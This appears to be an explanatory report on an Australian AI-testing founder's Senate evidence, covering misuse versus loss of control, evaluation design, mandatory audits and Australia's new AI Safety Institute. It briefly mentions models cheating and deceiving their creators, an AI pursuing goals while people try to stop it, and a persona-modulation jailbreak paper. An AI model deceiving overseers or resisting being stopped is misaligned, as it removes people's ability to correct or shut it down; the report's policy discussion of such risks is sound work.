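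Election manipulation, cyberattacks and bioterrorism are kinds of misuse, in which a person uses an obedient AI system to cause harm. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop the system. Good Ancestors' *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI* makes the same distinction. A developer can reduce misuse by refusing dangerous requests or limiting who has access, but neither step helps much if the system acts against its developer's wishes. A test for misuse measures how much more a person can do with the model's help, while a test for loss of control measures what the model can do, or tends to do, on its own.

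Some misuse was already happening by the time of the hearing. Tom Rogers, then Australia's electoral commissioner, had told the same inquiry in May 2024 that the use of deepfakes (realistic AI-made images, video and audio) was accelerating. Pour's own example, from 2025, was a fraud against the engineering firm Arup, in which criminals used deepfakes to impersonate senior executives and tricked an employee into transferring US$25 million. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but *Scalable And Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks For Language Models Via Persona Modulation*, a 2023 red-teaming paper that Pour co-wrote, found that leading models were still open to misuse.

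These examples support Pour's claim that AI-powered threats already exist, but they do not show that the threats are catastrophic. Even a US$25 million theft harms one company rather than a whole society.

The evidence on loss of control is less direct. In July 2026 Andrew Charlton, Australia's assistant minister for science and technology, said that powerful models were "already doing things their creators never intended". *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026) quotes his examples, which include cheating and deceiving. Such behaviour makes a system harder to supervise, but a developer who notices it can still retrain the model or shut it down.

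### How urgency fits a 2068 median

Pour does not mention his AGI forecast in the published Senate statement or the October 2024 talk, so any account of how it fits his warnings is an inference. The simplest explanation is that misuse does not require AGI. A model could help criminals break into hospital computers even if it could not do physical work and was poor at most desk work.

Loss of control probably requires a more general system, because the AI would have to keep working towards a goal while people tried to stop it. But the AI might not need robots if it could operate through computers alone. The relevant date in Pour's forecast is therefore closer to 2033, when AI matches people at cognitive work in his early case, than to 2068.

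Institutions also take time to build. In May 2024, Australia joined other countries in promising to "create or expand" AI safety institutes. The government announced one in November 2025 and planned to open it in early 2026, more than a year and a half after the promise. Between the promise and the announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5. If a government starts building an institute only after a model has clearly proved dangerous, it may have nobody ready to test that model.

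This second argument is not enough to explain why Pour wanted action in 2024. If an institute takes two years to set up and the danger cannot arrive before 2033, the government could start in 2031. A cautious government would start earlier, because staff need time to gain experience and laws can take longer to pass than an institute takes to set up. But Pour's case for acting "urgently" depends mainly on his claim about the next generation of models. Someone who doubts that those models would give attackers much extra help could accept his AGI forecast and still see no urgent need to act.

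### What a useful test measures

Testers can try to measure whether a model gives attackers much extra help. Pour explained how in his October 2024 talk at a FAR AI event.

Pour wanted tests to measure something consequential, and his example was a massive change in cybersecurity. He said many evaluations don't do this, and when a model reaches the level that is supposed to cause alarm, people say the result shows nothing important. A developer or government should therefore know before the test what result would change its mind.

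A test must also be valid, meaning that it measures what its makers say it measures. A model might answer questions about a dangerous subject very well without making anyone more dangerous, since the same facts may be in any library. Pour's remedy was a human baseline, in which testers measure what people can already do and compare that with what they can do with the model.

Suppose testers want to know whether a model helps beginners break into a company's network. They build a practice network and recruit 40 volunteers with no hacking experience. Half can use only the internet, and the other half can also use the model. After a day, 3 of the 20 people without the model have broken in. If 4 of the 20 people with the model have also broken in, the difference could easily be chance. If 12 of them have, that is strong evidence that the model helps beginners. The model could score 90% on a written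 security exam in either case, so the testers could not use the exam alone to determine whether it helps beginners break in.

Even with a good baseline, testers can answer only the question they chose. For instance, the experiment with beginners doesn't measure how much the model would help a skilled criminal. Testers would need another group of volunteers to find that out.

Pour also stressed ordinary software engineering. Testers run models on temporary simulated computers and must clear each one before the next attempt. Otherwise, files left behind by one attempt could make the next one easier or harder and distort the score.

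In his advice to other testers, Pour said some people spend too long writing about why evaluations matter when they could be building them and talking to the people who would use them. He preferred small improvements that a laboratory or government could adopt over an ideal test that neither could use.

### Compulsory tests and weak science

Pour's main complaint about policy was that evaluations were still voluntary. He wanted evaluations and audits to become mandatory "on some level", so that AI laboratories and other large organisations would have a reason to prioritise them. He did not say who should set the rules, which models they should cover, or what should happen when a model fails.

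He also said that the science of evaluations was "still really weak". Testers had no principled way to choose which risks to measure and could not be confident that they had covered those risks well, so an unsafe model could pass every test because nobody had thought of the right one.

Together, these two points create a difficulty that Pour did not address in his short talk. If a law requires tests that miss important dangers, a developer can pass them and call its model safe. The law may also lock in today's methods while researchers are developing better ones. But if testing stays voluntary, a developer under commercial pressure can skip even the tests that work. A modest rule might limit both problems by requiring developers to let outsiders test their models and to publish the results, without treating a pass as proof of safety. Pour's phrase "on some level" is compatible with such a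 rule, but he did not propose one.

Australia was considering its own testing rules at the time. In September 2024, the government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, including testing during development and after release. In November, the Senate Select Committee recommended a dedicated law that would list general-purpose models, such as large language models, among high-risk uses. The government's proposal was close to Pour's view that testing should be compulsory, but it placed the duty on the companies that develop and deploy AI, which can test their own products. Pour also wanted third-party testing.

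### The turn to cyber defence

By March 2025, Harmony had moved from testing frontier models towards defending companies from cyberattacks. Pour attributed the move to the growth of AI-powered attacks, which he said could "overwhelm traditional institutions and defenses". He wanted to help defenders keep up. He told Stockhead that Harmony was working most closely on the danger of AI systems that had become as good as the world's best human attackers. He thought the world would have to make decisions faster as threats changed faster, and would need many new tools and institutions.

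Harmony Intelligence says it had previously run cybersecurity tests on frontier models for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies. That work had prepared the company to build an AI that breaks into computers with the owner's permission, because a tester who can measure how well an AI breaks in already has much of what is needed to build one.

Official advice has since supported the general reasoning. In August 2026, NCSC New Zealand's *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* warned that attackers increasingly use AI to improve the speed, scale and sophistication of their attacks, and advised defenders to use it too. Australia's cyber security agency, ASD, likewise tells organisations to adopt AI security tools and check the results. It adds that criminals can misuse the same capabilities, and that defenders can get strong results without the most advanced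 models.

None of this shows that Harmony's product works better than others. Pour's Arup example also fits the product poorly, because the thieves deceived an employee, and a tool that searches software for security holes would not have stopped them. The example does illustrate his wider point that institutions need new defences, of which software testing is only one.

### Objections to Pour's case

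One objection is that Pour stood to gain from what he recommended. He ended his October talk by inviting anyone who needed evaluations, red-teaming or audits to contact him. His financial interest casts the most doubt on the promised export industry and the need for compulsory outside audits, because both would directly help companies like his. It matters less for the call for a public institute, which might hire private testers but might also do the work itself.

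People without a testing business also wanted an institute. More than 40 Australian AI experts asked for one in a joint submission to the inquiry. Lee Hickin of Microsoft, which sells AI and could face more scrutiny from an institute, told the committee that there was "not just a need, but a value" in Australia being represented among the countries with institutes. Their support makes it harder to dismiss the idea as a sales pitch. But Hickin spoke mainly about learning, development and skills, so his support for an institute does not extend to mandatory audits.

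Another objection is that too much attention to risk can limit the benefits of AI. Anton van den Hengel, chief scientist of the Australian Institute for Machine Learning, gave evidence a month before Pour. He told senators that a "focus on risk instead of opportunity" had made Australia slow to adopt AI and therefore slow to benefit, according to the University of Adelaide's *'AI is the technology of our time'* (2024). He also said that AI improves productivity 80% of the time. In *Dissenting report*, the opposition senators McGrath and Reynolds later expressed a similar concern. They accept that governing AI is one of the century's greatest policy challenges, but want rules that do not infringe on the opportunities AI offers.

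Sadler replied that safety and adoption go together. He said the government would not achieve its economic aims for AI unless it could satisfy Australians that it was working to make the technology safe. Some evidence supports this. In a Lowy Institute poll, more than half of Australians thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and a 2023 government discussion paper attributed slow adoption partly to low public trust. However, neither shows that a safety institute would persuade more businesses to use AI.

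Van den Hengel's objection also applies more strongly to some policies than others. Rules for every business that uses AI could slow adoption across the economy, while tests of a few frontier models would mainly burden large foreign developers. Australian users could still lose out if a developer delayed a release or avoided the country. The proposed guardrails would have covered companies that deploy AI in high-risk settings as well as those that develop it, so his objection applies more to the guardrails than to Pour's narrower request for an institute.

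### The two requests in December 2026

Australia now has the institute that Pour asked for. In November 2024, *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock* (2024) recommended that the government fund a national AI safety centre in its next budget, and quoted Sadler's evidence in support. The following April, The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* (2025) described Australia as the only signatory of the May 2024 declaration that had not yet kept its promise. The government finally announced the institute on 25 November 2025 (MLex, 2025). No source attributes the decision to Pour's evidence, and many others had made the same request.

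Australia's AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, aims to test new models and applications, support regulators, and influence how AI is developed and governed. This includes the testing that Pour wanted, but the institute has no stated power to make a developer hand over a model. Britain's AI Security Institute works with developers to test leading systems before their public release.

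Money may limit what the Australian institute can do. Dudley-Nicholson reports in *AI on a budget* that it will have a fraction of the funding of similar bodies overseas. Tim Ayres, the responsible minister, replied that it would have comparable features and could address the risks.

The Australian Government (2026) responded to the Senate inquiry in March 2026, sixteen months after the committee reported. Jay complained that the government had ignored AI's physical safety risks in its response and was moving far too slowly, although he hoped the institute would improve matters. In August, Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026), in *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, welcomed the government's support for a new parliamentary inquiry.

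Meeting Pour's request for mandatory outside audits would take more than an institute. The Australian body can test models itself, but none of its three stated goals is to require developers to undergo outside audits. An audit can also leave out the testing Pour described. An auditor might confirm that a company has a safety team and follows its own procedures without measuring what its models can help an attacker do.
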